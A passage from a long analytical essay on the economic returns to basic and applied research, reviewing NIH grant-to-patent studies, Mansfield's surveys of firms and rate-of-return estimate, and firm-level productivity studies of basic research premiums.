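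Companies' involvement was the best predictor of progress. When one of an article's authors worked in industry, the technology moved to human testing about eight times as fast, with a margin of error of three to 19 times. In the 2004 commentary *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis inferred that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the start and seldom pick up independent academic findings. If that is right, Bush was too optimistic in expecting industry to apply new knowledge readily. But companies may instead have joined the projects that already looked best.

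Ioannidis also suggested that many of the promises were premature. Biologists in the 1980s typically studied one or a few chemical pathways, but most common diseases turned out to involve dozens or hundreds of genes.

All 101 articles named a medical use in advance, so the study tested how well scientists foresee the uses of their work. Bush and Flexner made a different claim, that basic research pays off in ways nobody foresees. If one of the 101 findings had failed as a cancer treatment and later become the basis of a blood test, the study would have counted it as a failure. The study also had no comparison group of applied research, which might have done no better. The result is a good reason to distrust predictions about particular discoveries, as Bush did, but it is weak evidence about the total payoff of basic research.

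### NIH grants and the patents that followed

Grants are a better starting point than articles for finding out what public money bought. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) followed 365,380 grants, almost all of those the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2007. The NIH is the world's largest single funder of life sciences research.

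They looked for two kinds of link from a grant to a patent. In a direct link, the patent acknowledges the grant, as happens when a university patents its own discovery. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 requires institutions to report such patents. In an indirect link, the grant supports a published article and a company's patent later cites that article. Because a computer can search every patent for such citations, researchers don't have to guess in advance which disease will benefit or when.

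About 8.4 percent of the grants had a direct link to a patent, and 31 percent had an indirect link through an article. When Li and colleagues counted only patents on drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, the shares fell to under 1 percent and about 5 percent. Most of the traceable commercial use therefore came through articles that anyone could read, so a count of universities' own patents would miss it.

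To compare basic with applied research, Li and colleagues sorted the grants in several ways, mostly by the keywords that software assigned to their abstracts:

| More basic grants | More applied grants | Articles cited in company patents | Articles cited in patents on approved drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract names no disease | Abstract names a disease | 30% against 35% | Similar, but the more basic grants took longer |
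| No human subjects or patients | Human subjects or patients | Virtually identical | More basic grants kept gaining links after the others levelled off |
| Researcher's own proposal | Response to an NIH call for research on a set topic | Similar | Slightly more for the NIH calls |

Among grants that named no disease, research on simple organisms, such as bacteria, did almost as well as research on animals closer to humans.

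By the first test, basic research has a relative yield (defined in the previous section) of 30 divided by 35, or about 0.86. Hindsight's figures gave about 0.3 for science of all kinds. Li and colleagues concluded that basic research was nearly as productive as applied research, but that they had little evidence that it was much more productive.

The comparison probably understates any difference between the two groups. Applicants know that the NIH exists to improve health, so a biologist with no interest in cancer may still mention it in an abstract. Basic research is then counted as applied, which makes the groups look more alike. The more basic grants are also closer to the OECD's oriented basic research than to pure curiosity, because an agency with a medical mission funded them all. And a grant counts as a success if a single patent cites it, whether the patent is worthless or protects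 a drug that saves thousands of lives. If basic research has fewer but larger successes, as its defenders believe, this measure would not show that they are larger.

### Near-random differences in funding

A link from a grant to a patent doesn't prove that the grant caused the patent. The NIH may give more money to fields that are about to advance anyway, or pay for research that companies would otherwise have done. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) addresses both problems by using an oddity in how the NIH chooses grants.

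Scientific committees judge the applications and institutes fund them, but the two divide up research differently. About 180 committees each cover a scientific topic, such as how cells signal to each other, and review applications about many diseases. Most institutes cover a disease or a part of the body. A committee gives each application a raw score, then ranks it against the others that committee has seen. Each institute funds its applications in rank order until its money runs out.

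Whether a cancer application gets funded can therefore depend on applications about other diseases. Suppose the cell-signalling committee receives weak proposals on diabetes and heart disease one year. A mediocre cancer proposal will rank well there, while a better one may rank lower in a different committee with stronger competition. The cancer institute will then fund the mediocre proposal first.

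Azoulay and colleagues illustrate this with a cancer institute that can afford nine grants of $2 million each. They look only at the five applications just above the cutoff and the five just below it. Half of the ten are about cell signalling and half are about the physiology of tumours, and the two groups have the same average score and rank. Yet three of the five funded applications are about cell signalling and only two are about tumour physiology. Cell signalling therefore receives an extra $2 million for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

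The analysis used the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff. The windfalls came to about 5.6 percent of the money that a research area (one disease studied through one scientific topic) received in a year. The study compared areas with similar applications but different windfalls, and counted all later company patents related to each area, including those that cited no NIH research. If public money had merely replaced private money, this total would not have risen.

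In the January 2017 version of their working paper, which a journal published in 2019, they estimated that an extra $10 million in NIH funding produced 2.3 additional company patents, or one for every two to three grants. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding concerned a different disease from the one the money was for, so earlier studies that looked only within the same disease missed about half the effect.

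This is the best evidence so far on the marginal return, because it concerns the next grant an institute would fund rather than the average of all its grants. The NIH spends about a third of its money on clinical research and most of the rest on basic research, so the extra money probably went mostly to basic research. But Azoulay and colleagues did not separate the two, so their estimate of 2.3 patents is no evidence that basic research does better or worse than applied research at the margin.

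The patent count also doesn't measure the financial return. At 2.3 patents for $10 million, each additional patent cost about $4.3 million. Whether that is a good return depends on the value of the patents, and a few patents are worth far more than the rest. A company's profit from a patent leaves out the value to patients, which may be much larger.

### The distance from papers to patents

Li and colleagues counted only articles that a patent cites directly. Their count leaves out research that helped a company only through other scientists' later work. To find out how much research is linked to patents indirectly, Ahmadpoor and Jones matched 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research articles in a 2017 study.

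The study measured the shortest chain of citations between a patent and a research article. An article that a patent cites directly is one step away. An older article cited by that one is two steps away, unless a patent also cites it directly. Eighty percent of articles that had been cited at least once connected forward to a later patent, and 61 percent of patents connected back to an article. The usual distance was two to four steps, so counting only direct citations misses most of the connected research.

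The 80 percent figure is strong evidence against the view that scientists write only for each other. It does not mean that 80 percent of research is useful, because the number of possible connections grows quickly with each step. If every article cites 30 earlier ones, a patent that cites one article has up to 30 articles two steps away, 900 three steps away and 27,000 four steps away, and the inventor cannot have needed them all. TRACES had a similar problem with its oldest events.

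Ahmadpoor and Jones found that papers cited directly by patents, and the patents that cite them, had more impact within their own domains than other papers and patents did. So these papers tend to be good science by scientists' own standards as well. This fits Stokes's view that a project can seek understanding and use at once, and it counts against the idea that practical relevance makes research shallow.

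### HIV research that landed elsewhere

Defenders of basic research care especially about unexpected benefits, which patent counts do not measure. In *Knowledge spillovers from HIV research-funding*, Yaqub, Coburn and Moore (2023) tried to measure how often research money produces results outside its target, and how often those results are unexpected. They chose HIV because the NIH has spent over $70 billion on it and that money had a clear purpose.

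A study of 118,493 publications from a sample of HIV grants classed 62 percent as spillovers, meaning that they were about something other than HIV. Many of these were on closely related subjects, and discounting those lowered the estimate to 40 percent.

Researchers may have planned for a result to land in another field. To find out how often the results were unexpected, Yaqub and colleagues checked 1,000 publications on topics near HIV and 1,000 on topics far from it against the descriptions of the grants that funded them. About a quarter of the near ones and a third of the far ones seemed unexpected. If those proportions hold for all the spillovers, about 16 to 21 percent of all the publications were both outside the target field and unexpected.

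That is a substantial share for directed funding, and it supports Yaqub's earlier argument that accidents happen in targeted research too. Most spillovers were still foreseeable, since at least two-thirds matched what the grant had described. The NIH institutes closest to HIV produced fewer spillovers than others, which suggests that the breadth of a funder's mission affects how widely the results spread.

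The measure has two weaknesses. Scientists may leave out of a grant description any plans that reviewers would think irrelevant, so some results that look unexpected were probably intended. And a publication on another disease is an output that may not have helped anyone. The study also cannot show whether undirected research produces more surprises, because all the grants had the same target. In *Cross-disease spillover from research funding*, Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues later extended the method to grants for four diseases and 337,573 publications. They found that the frequency and direction of spillovers varied, so the HIV figures should not be generalized to all medical research.

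### Drugs and a smaller NIH

In 2025 the US administration proposed cutting the NIH's budget by nearly 40 percent. Azoulay, Li and Sampat, together with the economist Matt Clancy, asked what such a cut would have done in the past. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used reviewers' scores to identify the bottom 40 percent of grants from 1980 to 2007, which they called "at-risk". They then looked for links between those grants and new drugs. The study covered 557 small-molecule drugs, which are often taken as pills, that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2023, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*.

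| Link between the drug's patents and NIH research | All NIH grants | At-risk grants |
|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges a grant directly | 40 drugs (7%) | 14 drugs (3%) |
| A patent cites at least one article from a grant | 331 drugs (59%) | 286 drugs (51%) |
| At least a quarter of a patent's citations are to articles from at-risk grants | – | 65 drugs (12%) |

The 51 percent figure that led news reports is less informative than it looks. If reviewers' scores had nothing to do with which articles a patent cites, a drug whose patents cite four NIH-funded articles would have an 87 percent chance of citing at least one from the bottom 40 percent of grants. Of the 331 drugs whose patents cited any NIH-funded article, 286, or 86 percent, cited one from an at-risk grant. So the 51 percent may show little more than that drug patents tend to cite several NIH-funded articles. The researchers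 warned that a citation does not mean a drug "could never have been developed in its absence", which is why they added the stricter test that only 65 drugs passed.

The low-ranked, at-risk grants made up 40 percent of the total and had direct links to 14 of 40 drugs, or 35 percent, which is close to their share. Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* reports that drugs linked to at-risk research were no less valuable than others. They included Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of a form of leukaemia. If reviewers could reliably spot the research that leads to drugs, the bottom 40 percent should have done much worse.

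However, Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that better reviewer scores consistently went with better results, as measured by publications, citations and patents. Both findings can be true, because reviewers may be able to recognise solid research that other scientists will cite while having little idea which of it will lead to a drug. Fourteen drugs are also too few to rule out a moderate difference. Still, the evidence gives some support to Bush's view that nobody can predict which research will succeed, even within research that already has a medical purpose.

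This study is only partly a forward one because it starts from approved drugs as well as old grants, so it does not show how many at-risk grants led to nothing. It also assumes that research without an NIH grant would not have happened, although some scientists might have found other money. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) reports that the NIH rarely lets outsiders see reviewers' scores and keeps a right to veto what they publish. Several academics told the organisation that they had to cancel articles. If so, unflattering results may be missing from the literature, which would reintroduce a form of survivorship bias among published studies.

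### What citations leave out

Companies cite articles in patents mainly to satisfy the law. The citations help an examiner decide whether an invention is new, and applicants may list research that had no influence on the invention, just to be safe. Many patents also cover products that failed. A patent citation is therefore a sign that research was relevant to a commercial effort, but it doesn't show that the research produced a benefit. Checks against a survey of industrial lab managers suggest that citations to articles track the influence of public science better than citations to other patents, which examiners often add.

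Time limits bias the count against slow research, as they did in Hindsight and Retrosight. A grant from 2007 had at most ten years to appear in Li and colleagues' data, and research that didn't involve patients was still gaining links to approved drugs after the links from patient research had levelled off.

Some knowledge never reaches an article. A young researcher on an NIH grant may learn how to keep a difficult kind of cell alive, which is hard to explain in writing, and then take a job at a drug company. If the company's patents cite none of her old laboratory's articles, the grant gets no credit. This omission could be large, since Isenson thought that training was the main way undirected research had helped the Defense Department. Azoulay and colleagues' broader count of related patents recovers part of what is missed, because it includes patents that cite similar research from elsewhere.

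Patents can fail to cite research from decades earlier that made a treatment possible. Good Science Project gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that doctors can now use to treat sickle cell anaemia. The patents on the treatment do not cite the research that Francisco Mojica published in the early 1990s, which led to CRISPR. New surgical methods and better ways of caring for patients are also often missing from patent records, because nobody patents them.

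The method also works better in medicine than elsewhere, because patents in the life sciences cite scientific articles more heavily than patents in other fields. An engineering firm might use just as much public research but cite far less of it in its patents. Even for drugs, patents record much less public research than companies use. Good Science Project reports that over 90 percent of the patents in the FDA's register of approved drugs acknowledge no government funding, whereas managers of industrial laboratories say that public science informs more than 40 percent of their projects.

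## Surveys of firms that use academic research

Patents record only part of what companies take from public science, so some economists have surveyed the companies. For *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), Mansfield asked 76 large American manufacturers how many of their new products had depended on recent university research. He estimated from their answers that the social return on the research was 28 percent a year. He knew of no earlier attempt to calculate one for academic research as a whole.

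### The question and the answers

Mansfield drew a random sample of 76 firms from a *Business Week* list of major firms in seven industries. All of them took part, some only after long negotiation, and together they accounted for about a third of the sales of the major firms in those industries. He asked their top research executives what share of the products and processes they had brought to market between 1975 and 1985 would have been substantially delayed, or not developed at all, without certain university research from the previous 15 years. He counted a delay of a year or more as substantial.

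| Industry | Firms | New products that needed the research | New processes that needed it | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 6 | 27% | 29% | 8.8 |
| Instruments | 7 | 16% | 2% | 4.2 |
| Metals | 6 | 13% | 12% | 9.8 |
| Information processing | 25 | 11% | 11% | 7.0 |
| Electrical equipment | 14 | 6% | 3% | 5.3 |
| Chemicals | 15 | 4% | 2% | 6.8 |
| Oil | 3 | 1% | 1% | – |
| Average of industries | 76 | 11% | 9% | 7.0 |

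The average gives every industry the same weight, so six drug firms count for as much as 25 firms in information processing. Without the drug industry, the average for products would be 8.5 percent instead of 11. The executives also said that academic research had given "very substantial aid" to another 8 percent of products and 6 percent of processes. The firms could have developed these without it, but only with much more time and money.

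Research could count as necessary even if it did not supply the invention. For example, two professors, Kipping and Staudinger, laid the groundwork for industrial silicones by studying the chemistry of silicon compounds. Counting only inventions conceived at universities gives a smaller share. The consulting firm Gellman Associates had earlier examined 121 innovations from 1953 to 1973 and found that about 7 percent came from such inventions, rising to 14 percent among those it called radical breakthroughs. This fits the view that academic research matters most for the largest advances, but 7 percent of 121 is only about eight innovations.

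The seven-year lag is much shorter than the 30 years that Spector and colleagues found for important drugs, partly because Mansfield ignored research more than 15 years old and measured the lag from the last finding that the product needed. For example, a drug that depended on discoveries from 1966 and 1975 and went on sale in 1980 would have a lag of five years.

Mansfield (1998), an update with the same main title, *Academic research and industrial innovation*, repeated the survey for 1986 to 1994 with 77 firms, replacing the oil industry with machinery. The overall results were very similar, although some industries had changed a good deal. According to AcaWiki's short summary of the update, the lag had become significantly shorter. The agreement between the surveys makes it unlikely that the first result was an accident of sampling, but it does not rule out a bias in the executives' judgments,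 which would have affected both.

### From sales to a rate of return

Mansfield also asked about sales and cost savings, because the share of products that depended on research doesn't measure their value. He estimated that in 1985 the major firms in the seven industries sold $24 billion of products that they had introduced since 1982 and could not have developed in time without recent academic research. This was 3 percent of their total sales. New processes of the same kind saved them $7.2 billion, or 1 percent of their costs. He compared the resulting benefits with worldwide spending on academic research seven years earlier, excluding psychology and the social sciences.

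The cost figure is the most attractive part of the method. Mansfield avoided the survivorship bias of the tracing studies by including the cost of all failed experiments and of fields, such as astronomy, that rarely lead to products.

The following example uses simplified numbers, chosen to reproduce his result. Suppose the world spends $100 on academic research in one year.

1. Seven years later, American firms introduce processes that save them $10 a year and products that earn them $7 a year in gross profit. The $7 is what remains after subtracting profits lost on older products.
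2. Customers benefit as well. In earlier studies of new products, Mansfield had found that users gained about eight times as much as the innovating firm's gross profit. Eight times $7 is $56, which brings the total to $73.
3. Firms in other countries use the same research. Mansfield assumed that they gained as much as American firms, which doubles the total to $146 a year.
4. Without the research, someone would have made the same discoveries later. The firms thought that their products would have arrived at least nine years late on average, and Mansfield assumed eight. The $146 therefore arrives every year from year 7 to year 14 and then stops.

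The social return is the value of r that solves

100 = 146/(1 + r)⁷ + 146/(1 + r)⁸ + … + 146/(1 + r)¹⁴

which is 28 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Other countries gain half as much as the United States | 24% |
| Users gain four times the firms' profit, not eight | 22% |
| Research speeds up the products by three years, not eight | 20% |
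| Users gain nothing | 10% |
| Research speeds up the products by one year | 6% |

Many of Mansfield's choices were cautious. He left out all other industries, smaller firms, the training of students, any product that arrived more than 15 years after the research, and what customers gained from cheaper processes. He counted half the benefits of innovations that academic research had only aided. Excluding those innovations lowered his estimate to 23 percent.

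His treatment of the firms' own spending is harder to judge. He did not subtract what they paid for development, factories and start-up. To compensate, he held the yearly benefits at their average for the first four years, although benefits from earlier innovations had kept growing. For 53 earlier innovations, this method gave about half the true net benefit at an interest rate of 25 percent. It would also understate the net benefit of innovations that draw on academic research if they follow a similar pattern.

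The return depends most on the gains to users, which make up more than three-quarters of the benefits in the example. Mansfield's own estimate without them was 10 percent, or 5 percent if he also left out the innovations that research had only aided. He had good reason to count users' gains, since customers clearly benefit from new products. He checked the ratio on ten randomly chosen products that had drawn on academic research, and in every case users gained more than eight times the firm's profit. But ten products are a small sample on which to base most of a worldwide estimate.

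The length of the delay is also uncertain, because executives had to imagine how their industry would have developed without particular research. Mansfield wrote that a delay of three years would change his findings relatively little. In the example, that delay lowers the return by 8 points, but the investment is still good. But if rivals or government laboratories would have made the same discoveries within a year, the return would be mediocre.

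Another problem is that Mansfield's figure credits academic research with the whole benefit, though the firms' own engineers were also necessary. A study of industrial research could credit them with the same $146. Mansfield acknowledged that he had not tried to divide the credit. His figure describes what society would have lost without the academic research, so adding it to a similar figure for the firms' research would count the same benefit twice.

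He calculated a 97.5 percent probability that the true return was above 15 percent. This calculation allows for chance in which firms he sampled, but it takes all the assumptions above as correct.

The 15-year limit lowers the rate less than one might expect, because at 28 percent a dollar that arrives after 30 years is worth less than a tenth of a cent today. Counting the slow, large payoffs that defenders of basic research have in mind might therefore barely raise Mansfield's figure, even if those payoffs were valuable to a government with a low discount rate.

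### The Congressional Budget Office's review

President George H. W. Bush's administration cited the 28 percent figure in its budget proposals for 1992 and 1993 to argue for more spending on basic research. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, then asked the Congressional Budget Office to assess Mansfield's work, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *CBO Analyzes Study of Economic Benefits from Academic Research* (1993). Webre (1993) replied for the office in *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return* that the methods were generally sensible and that the estimate was probably "a reasonable order of magnitude". The true figure could be significantly higher or lower.

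Webre pointed out that academic scientists often use national laboratories, whose costs Mansfield had left out. In 1991 American universities spent $17.2 billion on research and development. The federal research centres they ran spent another $4.8 billion, and the government's own laboratories and agencies spent $6.9 billion on basic and applied research. Most of the laboratories' work had nothing to do with universities. But even if all of their spending counted as a cost of academic research, and the proportions were the same worldwide, the return in the example above would fall only to about 21 percent.

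Webre also gave two reasons why Mansfield's estimate might be too low. The first was that it left out trained people, whom many analysts consider the most important thing industry gets from universities. The second was that it included benefits only to American firms, but Webre seems to be mistaken about this, since Mansfield had doubled the American benefits to allow for other countries.

Webre's more important objection was that 28 percent is an average return, not a marginal one. Mansfield called his rate "incremental", but he meant the return on one more year of research, with all earlier science already paid for. He was comparing spending $100 this year with spending nothing, while a committee usually has to choose between spending $100 and $101.

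Additional research funding may go to different people from existing funding. Mansfield had found that the academics whose work firms used most already received a disproportionate share of research money. Webre inferred that a change in the budget would mostly affect unknown, early-career researchers. Some of them will be very good, so the return on their work could be higher or lower than 28 percent. Academic research had also grown from less than 0.24 percent of American GDP in the period Mansfield studied to 0.3 percent, and nobody had measured the return on the increase. Azoulay and colleagues' study of NIH funding handles this problem much better, although it measures output in patents instead of dollars.

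A government also cannot use an average to decide how to divide its budget between fields. One dispute at the time was over the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge and expensive particle accelerator. Few of its supporters expected commercial results within 15 years, so Mansfield's method could not have detected its benefits.

The same is true of the choice between basic and applied research. Suppose that half of the $100 in the simplified example pays for curiosity-driven research, and that none of this research leads to a product within 15 years. The other half must then have returned about 38 percent for the average to be 28 percent. Mansfield's result is therefore as compatible with curiosity-driven research having had no commercial return in the period he studied as it is with such research having done better than the rest.

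Webre concluded that Mansfield had vindicated Vannevar Bush's belief that scientists would reward the nation if it funded them and left them "to set their own agenda". But Mansfield did not ask the firms who had set the research agenda, so the survey could not show this.

### Who did the research that firms used

Mansfield's next survey came closer to answering that question. *Academic Research Underlying Industrial Innovations* (Mansfield, 1995) uses data from 66 firms in seven industries and more than 200 academic researchers. Webre describes an early version, in which each firm named the five academics whose work had contributed most to its new products in the 1980s. The firms named 321 people, and Mansfield asked these academics about their work and funding.

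Many of the academic researchers worked at the most prominent universities, and most were in applied fields, such as computer science and branches of engineering and chemistry. They already had close ties with industry, but most of their money came from federal agencies, often from two or more at once. They generally said that the government paid for their more fundamental work and companies for their more applied work, and that each kind of work influenced the other. In electronics, the main source of money shifted from the federal government, which provided about 80 percent in the 1970s, to industry, which provided about 80 percent in the 1980s.

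Mansfield calculated the 28 percent return using the costs of academic research in all the natural sciences. Webre suggested that it might be better described as the return on research in applied fields, but if those fields had produced all the benefits, the return on them alone would have been higher.

Researchers can also work in an applied field without having an application in mind. The academics' answers suggest that some of the useful research was fairly fundamental, but they provide little evidence that scientists help industry most when they ignore its problems. Mansfield noted that problems companies run into often prompt academic research.

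### What research managers value

Two other American surveys asked managers which kinds of university research helped them, without asking about particular products. Levin and colleagues published the results of the Yale survey in 1987. *Links and Impacts* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2002) used the 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey, to which nearly 1,500 companies replied.

The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) calls the agreement between the two surveys striking. In both, almost every field that managers rated as important belonged to engineering or the applied sciences. The main exception was chemistry, a basic science. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, materials science was important to the widest range of industries, followed by computer science. Drug companies, unlike the rest, relied heavily on biology.

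INFORMS's *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study* (2002), a summary from the journal's publisher, emphasises how many industries use public research. In 26 of 34 industries, at least half the respondents rated at least one field of university or government research moderately important or better. A firm could meet this low threshold if one field had helped with a few projects, so the result does not conflict with Mansfield's finding that about 90 percent of new products would have appeared on time without recent academic research.

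Public research was rarely the main source of ideas for new projects. Ninety percent of respondents listed customers as a source, and 74 percent listed their own manufacturing operations. Project Hindsight had found something similar for weapons. But public research helped firms finish projects about as often as it helped them start new ones, so counting only the inventions that began at a university would miss perhaps half of public research's influence.

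Firms got the knowledge mostly through published papers, conferences, informal conversations and consulting. Patents and licences mattered more to drug companies than to other firms, but even drug companies rated publications and conferences above them. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found for NIH grants. A university that keeps results secret until it can sell a licence may therefore contribute less to industry overall, while increasing the part of its contribution that is easiest to count.

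### Mansfield's question in Germany

In *Public Research and Industrial Innovations in Germany*, Beise and Stahl (1998) asked roughly 2,300 manufacturing firms almost the same question as Mansfield. They asked about innovations introduced from 1993 onwards, and included research at polytechnics and public laboratories as well as universities. Slightly less than 9 percent of the firms with innovations had at least one that, without recent public research, they could not have developed or would have developed at least a year later. In industries that spent heavily on research, the figure was 16 percent.

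The 9 percent can't be compared directly with Mansfield's 11 percent, because it is a share of firms and his is a share of products. Sales are easier to compare. The German products that had needed public research brought in about DM 20 billion, less than 5 percent of all sales of new products. New products made up about a third of total sales, so this was less than 2 percent of the total, compared with 3 percent in Mansfield's survey. Some difference is to be expected, because Beise and Stahl included firms with as few as five employees and counted products that were new only to the firm that made them.

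German public research cost about DM 25 billion a year. Beise and Stahl noted that comparing this with sales might suggest the system was too large, but they gave several reasons why their figures understated its benefits. The comparison is poor in any case, because sales don't measure social benefit. A firm's profit is much smaller than its sales, and the gain to its customers may be larger.

The German answers show more clearly what kinds of research managers notice, because Germany assigns different kinds to different organisations. When firms named particular institutes, they most often named those of the Fraunhofer Society, which does applied research under contract and gets about 30 percent of its budget from industry. They hardly mentioned the large federal laboratories, which began with nuclear reactors and later moved into fields such as aerospace and the environment.

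### Debts that executives do not see

A manager answering a survey is more likely to remember a contract with a Fraunhofer institute than a theorem in a textbook. The National Research Council warns against concluding from the surveys that physics and mathematics contribute little to industry. Discoveries in these fields often take a long time to become useful, and engineers first have to build them into subjects such as electrical engineering and materials science.

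Mansfield deliberately excluded research more than 15 years old. Beise and Stahl asked about "recent" research without specifying a number of years, because they did not want firms to trace all of microelectronics back to quantum theory. Limiting the period is a sensible way to find out what current research contributes, but it means neither survey can test whether curiosity-driven research produces benefits after several decades.

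Firms can also overlook recent academic research that they relied on indirectly. A firm that copies a rival's product may not know that the rival relied on a university, and a manufacturer that buys a better semiconductor may not know what research went into it. The research behind scientific instruments can be overlooked too. Mansfield gives the example of nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which is used to work out the structure of molecules and grew out of research at Stanford and Harvard. It became indispensable in many chemical laboratories, yet a chemist who uses it every day might not think to mention it when asked how universities contributed to a new plastic.

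Firms that spent a larger share of their sales revenue on research also reported that more of their products depended on academic work. The share of such products was about two percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of revenue spent on research. Mansfield thought one reason was that these firms followed academic research more closely. They may use more of it, but they may also be better at recognising where their ideas came from. A researcher could separate these explanations by independently tracing the histories of a random sample of the products that executives said owed nothing to universities.

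## The productivity premium on firms' own basic research

Mansfield's surveys depended on what executives remembered about their products. Economists have also used firms' accounts to test whether firms that do more research produce more from the same labour and capital. These studies cover research that firms do themselves, and several separate basic research from the rest. Most find a basic research premium, meaning that a dollar of a firm's basic research is associated with more output than a dollar of its other research and development (R&D). Some estimated premiums are so large that they are hard to believe.

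### Explaining output by labour, capital and research

A production function is an equation that relates a firm's output to what it uses. Griliches (1998), in *Productivity, R&D, and Basic Research at the Firm Level in the 1970s*, used a common form called Cobb-Douglas. (The paper first appeared in 1986.) Leaving out a term for general progress over time, it is

Q = A × L^a × C^b × K^g

Here Q is output, L is labour, C is physical capital such as buildings and machines, K is the R&D the firm has accumulated, and A is everything else that affects productivity. Griliches measured output mainly as value added, which is roughly sales minus the cost of bought-in materials. The exponent g is the elasticity of output with respect to R&D. If g is 0.1, a firm with 10 percent more accumulated R&D produces about 1 percent more from the same labour and capital.

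Firms don't report their R&D capital, K, so Griliches estimated it by adding up past R&D spending and assuming that 15 percent of the stock became obsolete each year. A dollar spent ten years ago counts as about 20 cents, and a dollar spent 30 years ago as less than one cent. This is reasonable for product development, since rivals soon catch up, but it gives almost no weight to research that takes decades to become useful. Griliches found that his results hardly depended on the formula. However, his spending records began only in 1957, so he could not have detected a 30-year lag with any formula.

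To let basic research count for more, suppose that each dollar of it is worth 1 + d ordinary R&D dollars, where d is the premium. If s is the basic share of the firm's R&D, its effective stock is

K(1 − s) + Ks(1 + d) = K(1 + ds)

Putting this in place of K and taking logarithms gives

log Q = log A + a log L + b log C + g log K + g log(1 + ds)

When ds is small, log(1 + ds) is close to ds, so the last term is about g × d × s. An economist can therefore fit the equation to data on many firms with the basic share as an extra variable. The coefficient on log K estimates g, and the coefficient on the basic share estimates g × d. Dividing the second by the first gives the premium, d.

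Griliches had data on about 1,000 of the largest American manufacturing firms, from 1957 to 1977, though complete records for only some of them. For 1967 he estimated g at 0.113 and the coefficient on the basic share at 0.396. The premium is 0.396 / 0.113, or 3.5, so a dollar of basic research counted for as much as $4.50 of other R&D. The same division for all six of his equations gives:

| Year | Firms | Coefficient on log K | Coefficient on basic share | Premium |
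|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 386 | 0.113 | 0.396 | 3.5 |
| 1972 | 386 | 0.135 | 0.340 | 2.5 |
| 1972 | 652 | 0.165 | 0.274 | 1.7 |
| 1972 | 491 | 0.126 | 0.499 | 4.0 |
| 1972 (narrower measure of output) | 491 | 0.115 | 0.517 | 4.5 |
| 1977 | 491 | 0.089 | 0.401 | 4.5 |

Griliches put the premium at 2.5 to 4.5, but his largest sample gave 1.7. The margins of error are also wide, and in the first three rows the coefficient on the basic share is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

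Griliches's three clearly positive estimates come from the 491 firms that he could also find in the 1977 census. That sample probably underrepresents firms that had closed or merged by then, so survivorship bias may have raised the estimated premium. Griliches thought selection was unlikely to matter much, because the average basic share and average productivity growth were nearly the same in all his samples. But the 1972 estimate is more than twice as high among the 491 firms as among the 652.

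Even the lowest estimate implies a large return. A typical firm among the 652 had value added of about $100 million and spent about $3 million a year on R&D, including about $78,000 on basic research at the average share of 2.6 percent. A firm whose share was 7.1 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) would have spent another $213,000 a year on basic research and that much less on other R&D. According to the equation, its value added would have been 1.9 percent higher, or about $1.9 million a year.

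### Estimates from other firms

The main earlier estimate was Mansfield's, from 1980. According to Griliches, Mansfield found a premium of about 2 to 1 when he compared 20 industries between 1948 and 1966, and about 16 to 1 when he compared 16 firms (ten in petroleum and six in chemicals) between 1960 and 1976. With so few firms, one or two unusually successful ones could account for much of the 16 to 1 premium. In 1981 Albert Link reported similar findings for 55 firms between 1973 and 1978.

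Mansfield's result for industries was weaker in later years. In a comment published with Mansfield (1984) in *R&D and Innovation*, the economist George Eads wrote that Mansfield had tried and failed to repeat the result with data from after 1966. Mansfield replied that this was not quite true. He said the equation fitted the later data much less well, but the effect of basic research was still statistically significant in "an appreciable number of specifications".

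*The Impact of R&D Investment on Productivity* (Lichtenberg and Siegel, 1989) used a much larger sample, with census data for 1972 to 1985 on over 2,000 American firms. These firms did 84 percent of American industrial R&D in 1976. Earlier studies had usually treated each firm as if it belonged to one industry, but many firms operate in several, and prices change at different rates in each. Lichtenberg and Siegel had data on individual plants, so they could adjust for prices industry by industry.

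They also used a different form of the equation, which avoids having to estimate K. Suppose that each extra dollar of accumulated R&D raises yearly output by ρ dollars. If nothing becomes obsolete, a firm that spends R on research this year raises its output by ρR, which is a fraction ρR/Q of the total. An economist can therefore compare productivity growth with R/Q, the ratio of research spending to sales, and read the coefficient as a yearly rate of return. Lichtenberg and Siegel's estimates were:

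| Type of spending | Estimated yearly return | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 134% | Yes |
| Applied research | 11% | No |
| Development | 1% | No |

Mansfield and Link estimated comparable returns on basic research, of 178 percent and 231 percent respectively. Griliches's figures for 1967 also imply a return of over 200 percent, based partly on his estimate that R&D as a whole returned 51 percent a year before allowing for obsolescence.

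The finding does not depend on a few extreme firms. When Lichtenberg and Siegel removed the most influential observations, the return on basic research was still 101 percent, and it was 92 percent when they used a method that gives less weight to extreme values. But development took 78 percent of these firms' R&D spending in 1976. Taken literally, the estimates mean that firms earned almost nothing on most of their R&D while a small part more than paid for itself every year. It is more plausible that firms that do basic research differ from other firms in some other way. At least half of the firms with figures on basic research reported doing none, so the study largely compares firms that do some with firms that do none.

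A more recent study found a premium only in some industries. In *Productivity Effects of Basic Research in Low-Tech and High-Tech Industries* (2012), Czarnitzki and Thorwarth applied Griliches's equation to 2002–2007 data on 353 manufacturing firms in Flanders. They measured accumulated R&D by the number of research employees. They classed chemicals, drugs, machinery, electronics and transport equipment as high-tech, and industries such as food, textiles, wood and metals as low-tech.

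| Firms | Premium, simple comparison | Premium, allowing for each firm's earlier output |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.3 | 1.6 |
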